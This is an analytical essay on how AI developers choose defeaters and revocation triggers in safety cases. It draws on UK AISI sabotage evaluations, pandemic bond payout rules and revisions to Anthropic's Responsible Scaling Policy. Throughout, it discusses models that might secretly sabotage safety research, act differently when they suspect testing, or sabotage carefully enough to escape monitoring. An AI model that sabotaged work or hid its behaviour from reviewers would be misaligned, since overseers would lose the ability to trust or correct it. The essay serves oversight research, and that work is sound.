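# Gaming and vagueness in the defeaters and revocation triggers that AI developers choose for themselves

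## What is a defeater, and why does it matter who chooses it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear power stations, aircraft and medical devices, often because a regulator wants to see reasons before it gives permission. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to take up the method. Part of their work concerns alignment: whether a model reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. (Not everyone likes the result. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds fault with how this younger literature understands safety cases and the reasons for having them.)

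A defeater is an observation or consideration that, if true, would undermine a claim in a safety case or the evidence for that claim. An assessor (a person or body outside the team that wrote the safety case who judges whether its argument holds) can ask the developer to name its defeaters in advance. But a developer who is free to choose them can choose ones that will never be met.

### A claim, its evidence and one defeater

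An AI company might use its own model as a research assistant, for instance to build a monitor that watches other models, and claim that "this model does not sabotage the safety research it is asked to do". Sabotage would mean doing that work badly on purpose, so that the monitor misses things it should catch.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe what evidence for such a claim can look like. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. The testers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would alter the tested model itself or some other model, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. Another AI model simulated the user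 and the output of the tools. An automated grader flagged suspicious transcripts, human reviewers read a subset of those, and every one they read turned out to be a false alarm. The testers found no sabotage by any of the four. (Two of the models often refused outright to do research they objected to, but an open refusal is not sabotage.)

Getting from those transcripts to the claim takes two steps, which *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes. The first step goes from the evidence to a claim about something measured, that reviewers confirmed no sabotage in these scenarios. The second step, which carries most of the risk of error, goes from there to a claim about something useful, that the model does not sabotage safety research in ordinary use.

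Suppose a developer builds a safety case on results like these and states one defeater: "unless a human reviewer confirms an act of sabotage in the model's research work". Whether this reasonable-sounding defeater protects anyone depends on what else could go wrong with the argument, and there is a standard way to work that out.

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) holds that an argument can fail in only three places. Its example is the inference that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, there is a *rebutting* defeater, which is a counterexample to the claim. If Tweety is a bat, there is an *undermining* defeater, which shows that the evidence is wrong. If Tweety is a chick of a species that flies, there is an *undercutting* defeater, which attacks the step from evidence to conclusion, because Tweety is a bird but may not be able to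 fly yet.

All of these have counterparts in the sabotage case. A reviewer who finds that the model quietly spoiled the training data for a monitor has a rebutting defeater. An undermining defeater would be that the automated grader overlooks subtle sabotage. This is a real concern because Souly and colleagues found their grader hard to tune without confirmed instances of sabotage. An undercutting defeater would be that the model behaves well because it suspects a test. In the institute's scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of being tested in 12.7% of cases without written-out reasoning and 17.1% with it; for Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of not being caught. The developer's single stated defeater covers none of this, because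 it is a rebutting defeater that applies only if the sabotage has already been discovered.

Real arguments can fail in many more ways. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) collected defeaters from ten papers and sorted them into seven categories: logical fallacies, changes in the operating context, invalid evidence, faulty requirements, structural weaknesses, deliberate attack, and uncertainty. In their small-drone examples, the claim that a battery holds enough charge for the flight fails if the battery monitor is uncalibrated, and the claim that a ground station keeps control fails if somebody jams the radio. Ten papers is a small base, as they acknowledge, and the categories overlap. Uncertainty and deliberate attack matter especially for AI. Uncertainty includes factors that nobody has yet identified, which no list can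 contain, whoever writes it. Deliberate attack matters because the possible adversary in the sabotage case is the system under test, rather than an outsider with a jammer.

### How engineers settle a defeater

Assurance 2.0 is a strict method for building safety cases. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out its rules for handling doubts, called defeaters. Anyone can attach a defeater to any part of the argument. Until someone investigates it, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on that one, up to the safety case's top claim.

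When the engineers investigate a defeater, they may refute it by building a smaller argument that it is false. If the doubt is that the grader overlooks subtle sabotage, they might have specialists read a random sample of the transcripts it passed. A refuted defeater stays in the file as commentary, and the original claim stands again. If the smaller argument instead shows that the defeater is true, the engineers call it sustained and must change the safety case, and perhaps the system too. A sustained defeater does not usually prove the claim false. A model may never sabotage anything even if the grader would miss it, but the developer no longer has grounds for saying so. Only an "exact" defeater, which directly negates the claim, proves the claim false when engineers sustain it.

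Engineers can also leave a defeater unresolved by accepting it as a residual doubt, on the ground that the risk it carries is too small to matter. The logical assessment then excludes it. Bloomfield and Rushby limit this with a scale of severity. A *significant* doubt is above the threshold for concern, and engineers must eliminate or mitigate it. A *minor* doubt is tolerable alone but may add up with others (ten might be acceptable, they say, and a hundred not). A group of minor doubts is *manageable* if its total stays below the threshold. *Negligible* doubts are trivial however many there are. Only negligible and manageable doubts may remain at the end. The scale is sensible, but Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried the method on an AI example in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) and found no procedure in it for assessing the risk of a doubt, so whoever writes the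 case has to judge where each one belongs on the scale.

A defeater's weight also depends on how the writer builds the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case with a table of its defeaters, some still open. Many would be fatal to an argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability. They matter less there because the safety case relies mainly on controls around the model. Using controls is a legitimate way to answer a doubt, provided they work.

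In Assurance 2.0, all this happens mostly before anyone approves the system, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe active defeaters as a temporary part of development and review. A defeater that a developer publishes in advance lasts longer. It describes something that could come to light later, so it is useful only if somebody is looking for it and acts when it appears.

### Revocation triggers and capability thresholds

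A revocation trigger is a stated condition on which a developer or regulator is to withdraw or reopen a claim, an approval or a deployment. It governs a decision, whereas a defeater bears on a claim. In the sabotage example, a confirmed act of sabotage defeats the claim. It is also a revocation trigger if the developer has promised to take the model off safety research when that happens. A developer can have either without the other. For example, it might concede that its claim has been defeated but keep using the model under closer supervision.

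A safety case can include a promise to shut the system down as one of its claims. Barrett and colleagues use a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which claims that the developer will take the system offline within a day of the main safety claim becoming false. They point out that to believe this, an assessor has to forecast whether executives would shut down a product despite the cost. The template lists the obvious defeater, that developers have an incentive to keep the system running.

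A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will apply further safeguards, reviews or restrictions. For example, if a model can give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, then the developer will guard the model against theft and restrict what it answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies in this if-then form since 2023.

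Thresholds are worth studying here because companies have publicly rewritten them several times and have had to decide whether particular models met them, whereas few alignment defeaters have been published. The developer's position is also much the same, since it writes the condition, runs many of the tests, announces the result and bears the consequences. If the conditions a company sets for itself tend to become weaker or vaguer as they come close to being met, the record of thresholds is where this is most likely to show.

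The comparison has limits, though. Crossing a capability threshold need not show that any safety claim was false, because the developer may have expected the ability and prepared safeguards. The exception is a claim that rests on the model's inability to do something, which is defeated if the model gains that ability. A developer may even be glad to announce a more capable model, but would not want to announce that a model it called trustworthy has been sabotaging research. The incentive to stay silent is therefore probably stronger for alignment defeaters than the threshold record would suggest. It is also harder to interpret an alignment defeater that is never triggered. Abilities have been rising, so a threshold that is never crossed eventually looks odd, whereas an alignment defeater might never be triggered either because the model is aligned or because nothing could trigger it.

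### What the chooser stands to gain and lose

A tripped defeater can delay a release, force new work on the model or the argument, and embarrass the company that published the claim. If the defeater is never tripped, the company avoids these problems and its argument looks tested.

A defeater's *detection power* is the probability that it trips if the claim it guards is false. Suppose a developer claims that its model does not sabotage research, and there is a 20% chance that this is false. Ignoring false alarms, a defeater with a detection power of 90% has an 18% chance of tripping, while one with a detection power of 10% has a 2% chance. Until then, the developer can report under either defeater that nothing has tripped.

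To the assessor those two reports should be worth very different amounts. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend weighing evidence with a measure due to the statistician I. J. Good,

$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)},$$

which compares how probable the evidence $E$ is if the claim $C$ is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Let $E$ be "the defeater has not tripped". For the strong defeater the ratio is 1 to 0.1 and the measure, in natural logarithms, is about 2.3. For the weak one the ratio is 1 to 0.9 and the measure is about 0.1, close enough to zero that Assurance 2.0 would treat the claim as unsupported. But an assessor can draw this distinction only with some idea of the detection power, and a bare statement that no defeater has tripped does not supply one.

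The length of the list can also mislead. Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. In their worked example, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Four of six doubts have been eliminated, and the remaining two are that the test users or the conditions of use were untypical. A writer who had never thought of those two would have reported four out of four. To guard against this, they include a standing defeater that the list may be incomplete, and reviewers can add to the list. Assurance 2.0 has a related problem in its optional probability calculation, where Bloomfield and Rushby note that cutting out a whole branch of the argument raises the calculated confidence in the top claim. They answer that the cut leaves a logical gap that somebody then has to repair, but this safeguard depends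 on somebody noticing the gap.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, use the term "defeater hacking" for deliberately omitting, misclassifying or selectively picking defeaters to make a case look stronger than it is. They describe it as a risk that remains even with good documentation, but do not measure how often it happens. A team could also pick a weak defeater in good faith. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, in which the team sets out to show that the system is safe and is then prone to notice evidence that fits that conclusion.

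Still, the developer usually knows best where its argument is weak. Bloomfield and Rushby say that confidence in a system requires near-complete understanding of how it works, and that assessors review the developers' work without redoing it. An outsider can lack much of that understanding. In the sabotage tests, the UK institute could read the full reasoning text of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. It had to reverse-engineer Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, by inspecting the requests the tool sent, to make its scenarios realistic, and it relied on its own staff's logs for a sample of ordinary use. An assessor in that position who wrote the defeaters alone would probably miss some that the developer's engineers could name at once. The developer also has a selfish reason to want good defeaters, at least for internal use, because a saboteur would spoil the developer's own research.

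Barrett and colleagues would have the team that writes the case look for defeaters first, then colleagues from elsewhere in the company, then outsiders, much as a court hears both a defence lawyer and a prosecutor and expects their biases roughly to cancel. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. The court analogy is fair for bias but weaker for knowledge, because a prosecutor can usually get at the evidence, while an outside challenger to an AI developer may see only what the developer agrees to show.

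## In what ways can a stated defeater fail to trip?

In July 2017 the World Bank sold the first pandemic bonds. Investors put up $320 million for three years and collected interest on it. They would get their money back at the end unless an outbreak met the bonds' conditions, in which case some or all of it would go to the world's poorest countries to fight the disease. Swaps, contracts that provided the same kind of cover without a bond, raised the total to $425 million.

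The scheme was meant to pay out quickly, because donors had been slow to fund the response to the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014. *Global health futures?* quotes the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, telling an applauding audience that in the next outbreak, "with the first case, we have a bunch of cash".

The conditions were stricter than that. At the launch, the World Bank (2017) described them as levels of contagion that included the number of deaths and the speed of spread. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that a first Ebola payout of $45 million required 250 officially confirmed deaths, with at least 20 in a second country, and a growing number of new cases.

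An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo began on 1 August 2018. By the time it ended in June 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths. Confirmed deaths had passed the first threshold by December 2018, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a trade directory that follows such bonds. But nearly everyone who died was in one country. Only four people died in Uganda, after a family crossed the border to seek treatment, as Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, note. The bonds paid nothing. (A separate cash fund in the same scheme, with looser rules, gave $50 million.)

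The bonds did pay out for COVID-19. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions, which included 250 deaths in the countries it lends to, more than one country with at least 20 deaths, a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak, and exponential growth in cases across those countries. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, calculated the growth, using two weeks of WHO data each time. On 9 April 2020, it made its first calculation and found that no payout was due. In a report dated 16 April, it found that the growth condition had been met from 31 March. On 27 April the scheme's steering body allocated 64 countries a total of $195.84 million, the most the scheme could pay for a coronavirus. The World Bank points out that its poorest members had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the last condition was met. Still, the earliest possible date for a payout was 9 April, 100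 days after China reported the outbreak.

The Ebola payout failed without anyone cheating. WHO supplied the death counts and an independent firm did the arithmetic, safeguards that most AI developers don't offer. Madhav and colleagues defend the bonds on the grounds that the World Bank had designed them for epidemics in several countries, so critics should have argued about what the scheme covered. That is fair, but it is little help to anyone who relied on Kim's description of the bonds instead of the 386-page prospectus.

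Madhav and colleagues suspect that the growth condition came out of bargaining between recipients, who wanted money early, and investors, who wanted indisputable proof that it was needed. Global Health Advocates, a group that Tacheva and colleagues cite, said the scheme had to make payouts unlikely in order to attract investors. An AI developer that writes its own defeaters doesn't have to bargain with anyone over the wording.

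### Four steps between a false claim and a tripped defeater

Suppose that a safety claim is false. Before a defeater trips, the condition it describes has to arise where someone is looking. Someone, or some tool, has to record it. Someone then has to judge that the record fits the wording, and someone with the authority to do so has to declare that the defeater has tripped. Detection power is the product of four probabilities:

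$$D = p_{\text{arise}} \times p_{\text{record}} \times p_{\text{judge}} \times p_{\text{declare}}$$

Each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the claim is false and the earlier steps have succeeded.

Because the probabilities multiply, four steps that each work 90% of the time give a detection power of only 66%. To reach 90% overall, each would have to work about 97% of the time. Detection power also can't exceed the reliability of the weakest step, so a developer that didn't want its defeater to trip could undermine one step and leave the other three working well for outsiders to see.

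A **narrow** trigger fails because its condition never arises, even though the claim is false. The Ebola outbreak was as deadly as feared, but it did not trigger the pandemic payout because it stayed in one country. In the sabotage example, a developer might choose the defeater "the model corrupts the training data of a monitor". A model could leave the data alone and still spoil the research by choosing an experiment that it expects to be uninformative, or by leaving an awkward result out of its summary. Every "and" in a condition narrows it further. *The future of pandemic financing*, by Meenan, counts seven conditions that all had to hold for the pandemic payout. Each condition can have a good reason, since extra conditions reduce false alarms, but whoever adds them should work out how many true alarms would be lost as well.

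The condition in an **unobservable** trigger may occur without anyone observing it, or in a form that leaves no usable record. "The model secretly pursues a goal of its own" would defeat most claims of alignment, but on its own it describes nothing a reviewer could find in a log. A more concrete condition can be just as hard to observe. If a developer keeps no logs of how its own staff use the model, sabotage in that work will leave little trace. The bonds had a similar problem. Madhav and colleagues point out that case counts are hard to verify without laboratory confirmation, and that the poor and fragile states with most to gain from a payout may have the fewest laboratories. Tacheva and colleagues add that some deaths in Uganda may have gone unreported.

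Whether a defeater trips also depends on who monitors for it. A country that stands to receive a payout has a reason to improve its surveillance. Madhav and colleagues count this as a benefit of such schemes, though one that investors may dislike. Like those investors, an AI developer loses if the defeater trips, but it also runs the surveillance.

A **lagging** trigger produces a record, but too late. The pandemic bonds required 12 weeks to pass and then two more weeks of data. Tacheva and colleagues quote a comparison with the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when WHO's estimate of the cost of an effective response rose from $5 million in the first month to $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. An estimate of detection power therefore needs to specify a deadline. A trigger might have a good chance of tripping within two years of a model's release and almost none before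 the developer decides whether to release it. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research has this weakness, since a change in the pace of research takes months to show. Waiting can still be worthwhile, because early data on an outbreak are sparse and a trigger that waits will raise fewer false alarms.

An **ambiguous** trigger can fail to trip because reviewers disagree about whether the record fits its wording. If the defeater is "serious sabotage" and the model has left a failed experiment out of its report, one reviewer could reasonably call this sabotage and another sloppiness. Even words that look plain can be disputed when a lot depends on them. Madhav and colleagues recall the litigation over whether the two aircraft strikes on the World Trade Center in 2001 were one event or two, when large insurance payments depended on the answer. A developer that promised to withdraw a model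 after "two incidents" would face the same question if, say, the model ran one faulty experiment on two datasets.

People can still dispute the result of a precise trigger. Madhav and colleagues imagine a fund that pays out when 20 people have died of Nipah virus. Forty people fall ill, and 19 die within three weeks. The last patient dies a week later, bringing the total to 20 when the outbreak is already over. Everyone can agree that the condition has been met and still disagree about whether the fund should have paid.

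A **discretionary** trigger, typically worded with a phrase such as "if we determine that", leaves the final decision to someone's judgment. WHO's declarations of international health emergencies work in roughly this way, and Madhav and colleagues cite an analysis that found that its committees had not applied their criteria consistently. They also warn that a body may become more or less willing to declare an emergency once a declaration triggers funding. A developer with money at stake would presumably become less willing to declare that its own trigger had been met.

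There is still a case for discretion, because nobody can list every bad event in advance and an expert can respond to an unforeseen one. In the Congo, the flexible cash fund paid out when the strict trigger was not met. But the donors who controlled that fund were spending money they had already set aside for outbreaks, whereas an AI developer that declares its own defeater met may be giving up a product.

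A single defeater can easily have several of these faults. The defeater "If we determine that the model has engaged in serious sabotage of internal research" is discretionary and ambiguous, and it is also unobservable if nobody logs the research.

### When a trigger trips and nothing happens

A revocation trigger can also pass through all four steps and change nothing, because the developer announces that the condition has been met and carries on. This failure doesn't count in the calculation of detection power, since the condition was detected. The company may have made a weak promise from the start ("we will review our approach"), or it may break its promise or keep it too slowly. After the pandemic bonds tripped, the last of the money did not reach the recipients until 30 September 2020.

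To estimate how much a trigger protects people, an assessor can multiply its detection power by the probability that the developer acts in time once it trips. Suppose a trigger has a power of 0.9, but the developer has only a 10% chance of acting in time. The product is 0.09. A trigger with a power of only 0.105 would protect people slightly more if the developer were certain to act in time.

The two quantities also affect each other. Managers have little reason to resist declaring a trigger that has no consequences, so such a trigger may have high detection power. If the developer then attaches a serious consequence to it, such as a halt to deployment, managers may stop declaring it. A company's record of promptly declaring triggers with minor consequences is therefore weak evidence about what it would do when the consequences are serious.

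### How much silence is worth

The following numbers are invented. A developer claims that its model does not sabotage safety research. If the claim is false, there is a 60% chance that the condition in its defeater arises in work that someone is monitoring, a 50% chance that the monitoring then records it in a recognisable form, a 50% chance that reviewers judge it to fit the wording, and a 70% chance that management declares it. None of these figures looks scandalous. Their product is

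$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.105.$$

Suppose also that an assessor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the claim is false, and that the defeater has a 1% chance of tripping by mistake when the claim is true. If the defeater stays silent, Bayes' theorem gives the remaining doubt:

$$P(\text{false}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{0.1\times(1-0.105)}{0.1\times(1-0.105)+0.9\times(1-0.01)}\approx 9.1\%.$$

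The assessor's doubt has fallen from 10% to 9.1%. If the defeater had a detection power of 0.9, the fact that it didn't trip would have lowered the doubt to about 1.1%.

If 1,000 developers make this claim and 100 of them are wrong, the weak defeater catches about 10 of those 100. About 980 developers can then report that nothing has tripped, and about 90 of them have a model that sabotages research. With the strong defeater, roughly 900 developers can report that nothing has tripped, and only 10 of them have such a model.

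A weak defeater is also less informative when it does trip. Among the 1,000 developers, it trips for about 10 whose claims are false and for nine whose claims are true, so a developer whose defeater has tripped can reasonably say that it is probably about as likely to be a false alarm as not. The exact chance that the claim is false is 54%. With a power of 0.9 and the same rate of false alarms, that chance would be 91%, and the excuse would be much harder to believe.

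Repeated reviews in which the defeater doesn't trip add less assurance than a developer might claim, because the reviews are seldom independent. If each of ten reviews had an independent 10.5% chance of catching a false claim, and the defeater tripped in none of them, the doubt would fall to about 3.9%. But if the defeater didn't trip at the first review because its wording leaves out what the model is doing, it won't trip at the other nine for the same reason.

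### Faults that are too rare to see

Even a well-worded defeater with honest people behind it may not trip if the fault is rare. Suppose that a model sabotages its work once in every 10,000 uses, at random, and that testers would recognise sabotage whenever they saw it. The chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 independent tests is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

So the testers have more than a 90% chance of finding nothing. If the model is then deployed and handles a million tasks a day, it will sabotage about 100 of them.

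Drug researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives an approximation for samples of more than 30. If none of *n* patients has the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. A thousand clean tests therefore leave open a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the rate in the example. Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 clean tests.

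*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, which matters when a claim is about one kind of work. If only 500 of those 30,000 tests involve safety research, the limit for safety research is 3/500, or 0.6%. A developer could truthfully advertise 30,000 clean tests and still have shown rather little to support a claim about safety research.

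The upper limit is the highest fault rate that the tests have not ruled out, not an estimate of how common the fault is. A side effect that does not exist still gets a limit of 3/*n*, which can look alarming in a small trial. Likewise, a developer with 1,000 clean tests cannot yet rule out a sabotage rate of 0.3%, but those tests are not evidence that the rate is that high.

Reviewers of drug trials ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. Thoroughness matters in tests for sabotage too, because the rule of three assumes that testers detect every case. If they would recognise only half, they need about 60,000 clean tests, rather than 30,000, to exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, which may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is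 probably being tested. Clean tests, however many, would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes that nobody is checking.

### What the product leaves out

The four steps are not independent, so an assessor who estimates each probability separately and multiplies the averages can be badly wrong. Suppose that half of the possible saboteurs are clumsy and half are careful. A clumsy saboteur has a 90% chance of leaving a record and, if there is one, reviewers have a 90% chance of recognising what it shows. For a careful saboteur, both figures are 10%. Each step averages 50%, and multiplying those averages gives a 25% chance that both steps work, but the true chance is 41%.

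But the two steps catch 81% of clumsy saboteurs and only 1% of careful ones. If the careful ones do most of the damage, the average detection power overstates the protection, even when the assessor calculates it correctly. Pressure inside a company can also make the steps fail together. Before an important launch, the same managers might cut back the monitoring, read the defeater's wording strictly and delay an announcement.

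The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Nobody has a collection of models with safety claims known to be false, on which to count how often a defeater trips. Estimating the chance that management will declare an embarrassing result requires predicting how people will behave, and some of them may not yet hold the job. An assessor who reports a detection power of 0.105 is claiming more precision than these estimates can support.

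An upper limit on the chance that a defeater trips is easier to establish. If 40% of the model's research happens where nobody keeps logs, and sabotage is just as likely there as elsewhere, then the defeater will miss at least 40% of single acts of sabotage, however well the other steps work. An assessor can often set such a limit from a few facts about logging and staffing, without guessing at anybody's motives. The product of the steps' probabilities is most useful as a rough limit of this kind, for finding the step that most reduces the chance of tripping.

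### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls a test that a claim could hardly have failed "bad evidence, no test". By the minimum standard in Mayo (2018), people have no evidence for a claim if they have done nothing to rule out the ways it may be false. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) adds that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that probably would have found evidence of a flaw if there were one. Mayo calls this probability severity. For a defeater that either trips or does not, severity is the same as detection power.

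One of Mayo's examples shows how a test can look demanding and have almost no severity. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for clinical trials at Duke University in which a statistical model by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins was to choose the chemotherapy for each tumour. The standard check on such a model is to test it on data that was not used to build it. A student later revealed that the team had removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, at another cancer centre, repeated the work and properly separated the data for building the model from the data for testing it, the predictions were no better than chance. Potti dismissed this result, saying they had not used his method. Serious evidence against the model was available for years, but according to Mayo the trials closed only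 when it came out that Potti had exaggerated his honours on his CV.

An AI developer could do the same with transcripts. If it sets aside the troubling ones as unrepresentative and then reports that its defeater has not tripped in the rest, the report is true, but the claim has passed no test. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), by contrast, applies Mayo's standard to build a test for predictive algorithms, designed so that an algorithm lacking the property in question will probably fail.

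Mayo would not make the calculation with a 10% starting doubt. In Mayo's view, probability measures how well a method catches errors and, except in special cases, does not apply to the claim itself. Mayo also objects to the Bayes factor, a popular Bayesian shortcut that compares how well two rival hypotheses predict the data. Seeing one white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it does almost nothing to show that the proportion is 90%, because the comparison leaves out every other proportion.

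The same mistake is easy to make with safety claims. Suppose a defeater has a 95% chance of catching a clumsy saboteur, a 2% chance of catching a careful one, and a 1% chance of tripping when the model is innocent. The defeater is then about 20 times as likely to stay silent if the model is innocent as if it is a clumsy saboteur. A developer could present that ratio as strong evidence of innocence. But the ratio for a careful saboteur is only about 1.01, so silence gives the assessor almost no evidence that the model is innocent rather than a careful saboteur.

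Defenders of Bayes factors reply that, once the data are in, only the probabilities of those data under the rival hypotheses should count, and the severity of the test adds nothing. This dispute matters less than one might expect when assessing defeaters. The observation here is that the defeater has not tripped, and anyone who honestly estimates how probable that would be if the claim were false has already taken the quality of the test into account. The developer's choice of test can still mislead an assessor. If the developer runs 20 checks, finds a problem in one, and publishes the other 19 as its defeaters, it was certain in advance that those 19 would not trip. An assessor can allow for this under either philosophy, but only if they know how the developer selected the 19, which the published list does not show.

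### Rescuing a claim after the fact

Mayo takes the word "severity" from Karl Popper, who worried about theories that no observation could count against. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), Popper describes telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a certain amount, and astronomers who photographed an eclipse that year could have found that it did not.

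Popper distinguished two ways for a theory to escape refutation, and a defeater can fail to trip in either way. Some theories are too vague from the start to be refuted. Popper put psychoanalysis in this group and compared the vagueness of astrologers to a soothsayer's trick. An ambiguous defeater is likewise too vague to trip. Other theories begin with definite predictions, and when these fail, their supporters reinterpret the theory or the evidence until the two agree again. Popper accused the followers of Marx of doing this. He wrote that such a rescue is always possible but lowers or destroys the theory's scientific standing. A developer attempts the same kind of rescue when its defeater is about to trip and it decides that the wording meant something else.

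Popper's remedy was to settle beforehand which observations would count as a refutation, and a stated defeater attempts to do the same. But Popper wanted to separate science from non-science, and he granted that an untestable theory might still contain a good deal of truth. A model whose developer has chosen an empty defeater may also be perfectly safe, though the defeater gives nobody a reason to think so.

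Scientists often revise their theories after a failed prediction, and not every such revision is just a way to rescue the theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper considered a revision proper only if it aimed at new predictions that could themselves turn out false.

That condition carries over to defeaters quite well. Suppose a reviewer finds that a model has left unfavourable results out of a research report. The developer could reword its defeater to count only deliberate omissions. The new defeater would rule out less than the old one, and it would depend on the model's intentions, which nobody can observe. Or the developer could argue that the model never saw the missing results because a faulty tool had cut off the end of a long file. The developer can then repair the tool, predict that the omissions will stop, and name their return as a new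 defeater. This explanation may also be wrong, but the next few reports would show it.

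## How have developers rewritten their thresholds, and why?

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also moved, merged and dropped thresholds. Some of these revisions corrected mistakes. Others made a threshold harder to reach, or kept the threshold but required less of the company once it was reached.

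A company can weaken a threshold without changing its wording. It can accept weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold, or promise to do less if a model reaches it.

### Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2025

The first version sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic applied ASL-2 to its models at the time and reserved the stricter ASL-3 for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it recalled that it had specified these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what such models could do.

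Version 2.0, released in October 2024, turned one of the original triggers into a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations. The trigger was autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep copies of itself running and get round obstacles without human help. Previously, a model with that ability would automatically have needed stricter safeguards. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level called for the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3.

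The same update dropped the tests that Anthropic had specified in advance. The company now had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. A fixed test applies whether or not the developer likes the result, but it may be the wrong test. Anthropic argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be triggered well before there was any real danger, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. An affirmative case also has the advantage of putting the burden of proof on the developer, so that doubt favours more safeguards. Anthropic says it has followed this in practice, applying the safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. But Anthropic itself judges whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

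The original policy also included a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods). Anthropic was to design its tests so that a model would trigger them that far before it became dangerous. Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how much a model's results would improve with further scaling and research. It also lengthened one of the intervals between full assessments, from three months' worth of improvements to six.

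In notes published with the update, Anthropic admitted that it had recently fallen short of both rules. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. The delay hardly matters, and Anthropic said it had made the tests better. Anthropic also conceded that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, so it had promised something it did not know how to do. Still, it missed two of its own rules and then relaxed both. It responded differently to another lapse, in which some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic said it would track such gaps systematically from then on.

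In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also dropped Anthropic's promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic called this needlessly complex because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

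The reason is plausible, but the new promise is much harder to check. Anybody could see whether Anthropic had produced the document that the old promise required by a certain point, whereas Anthropic can keep the new promise, which is to think again, without producing anything. The old promise would also have taken effect soon. Two months after the change, Anthropic put its first model under ASL-3, and by then it would have needed to say how it would recognise a model that required ASL-4.

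Version 2.2, in May 2025, kept every threshold the same but narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, the rules meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it had to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated the standard days later.

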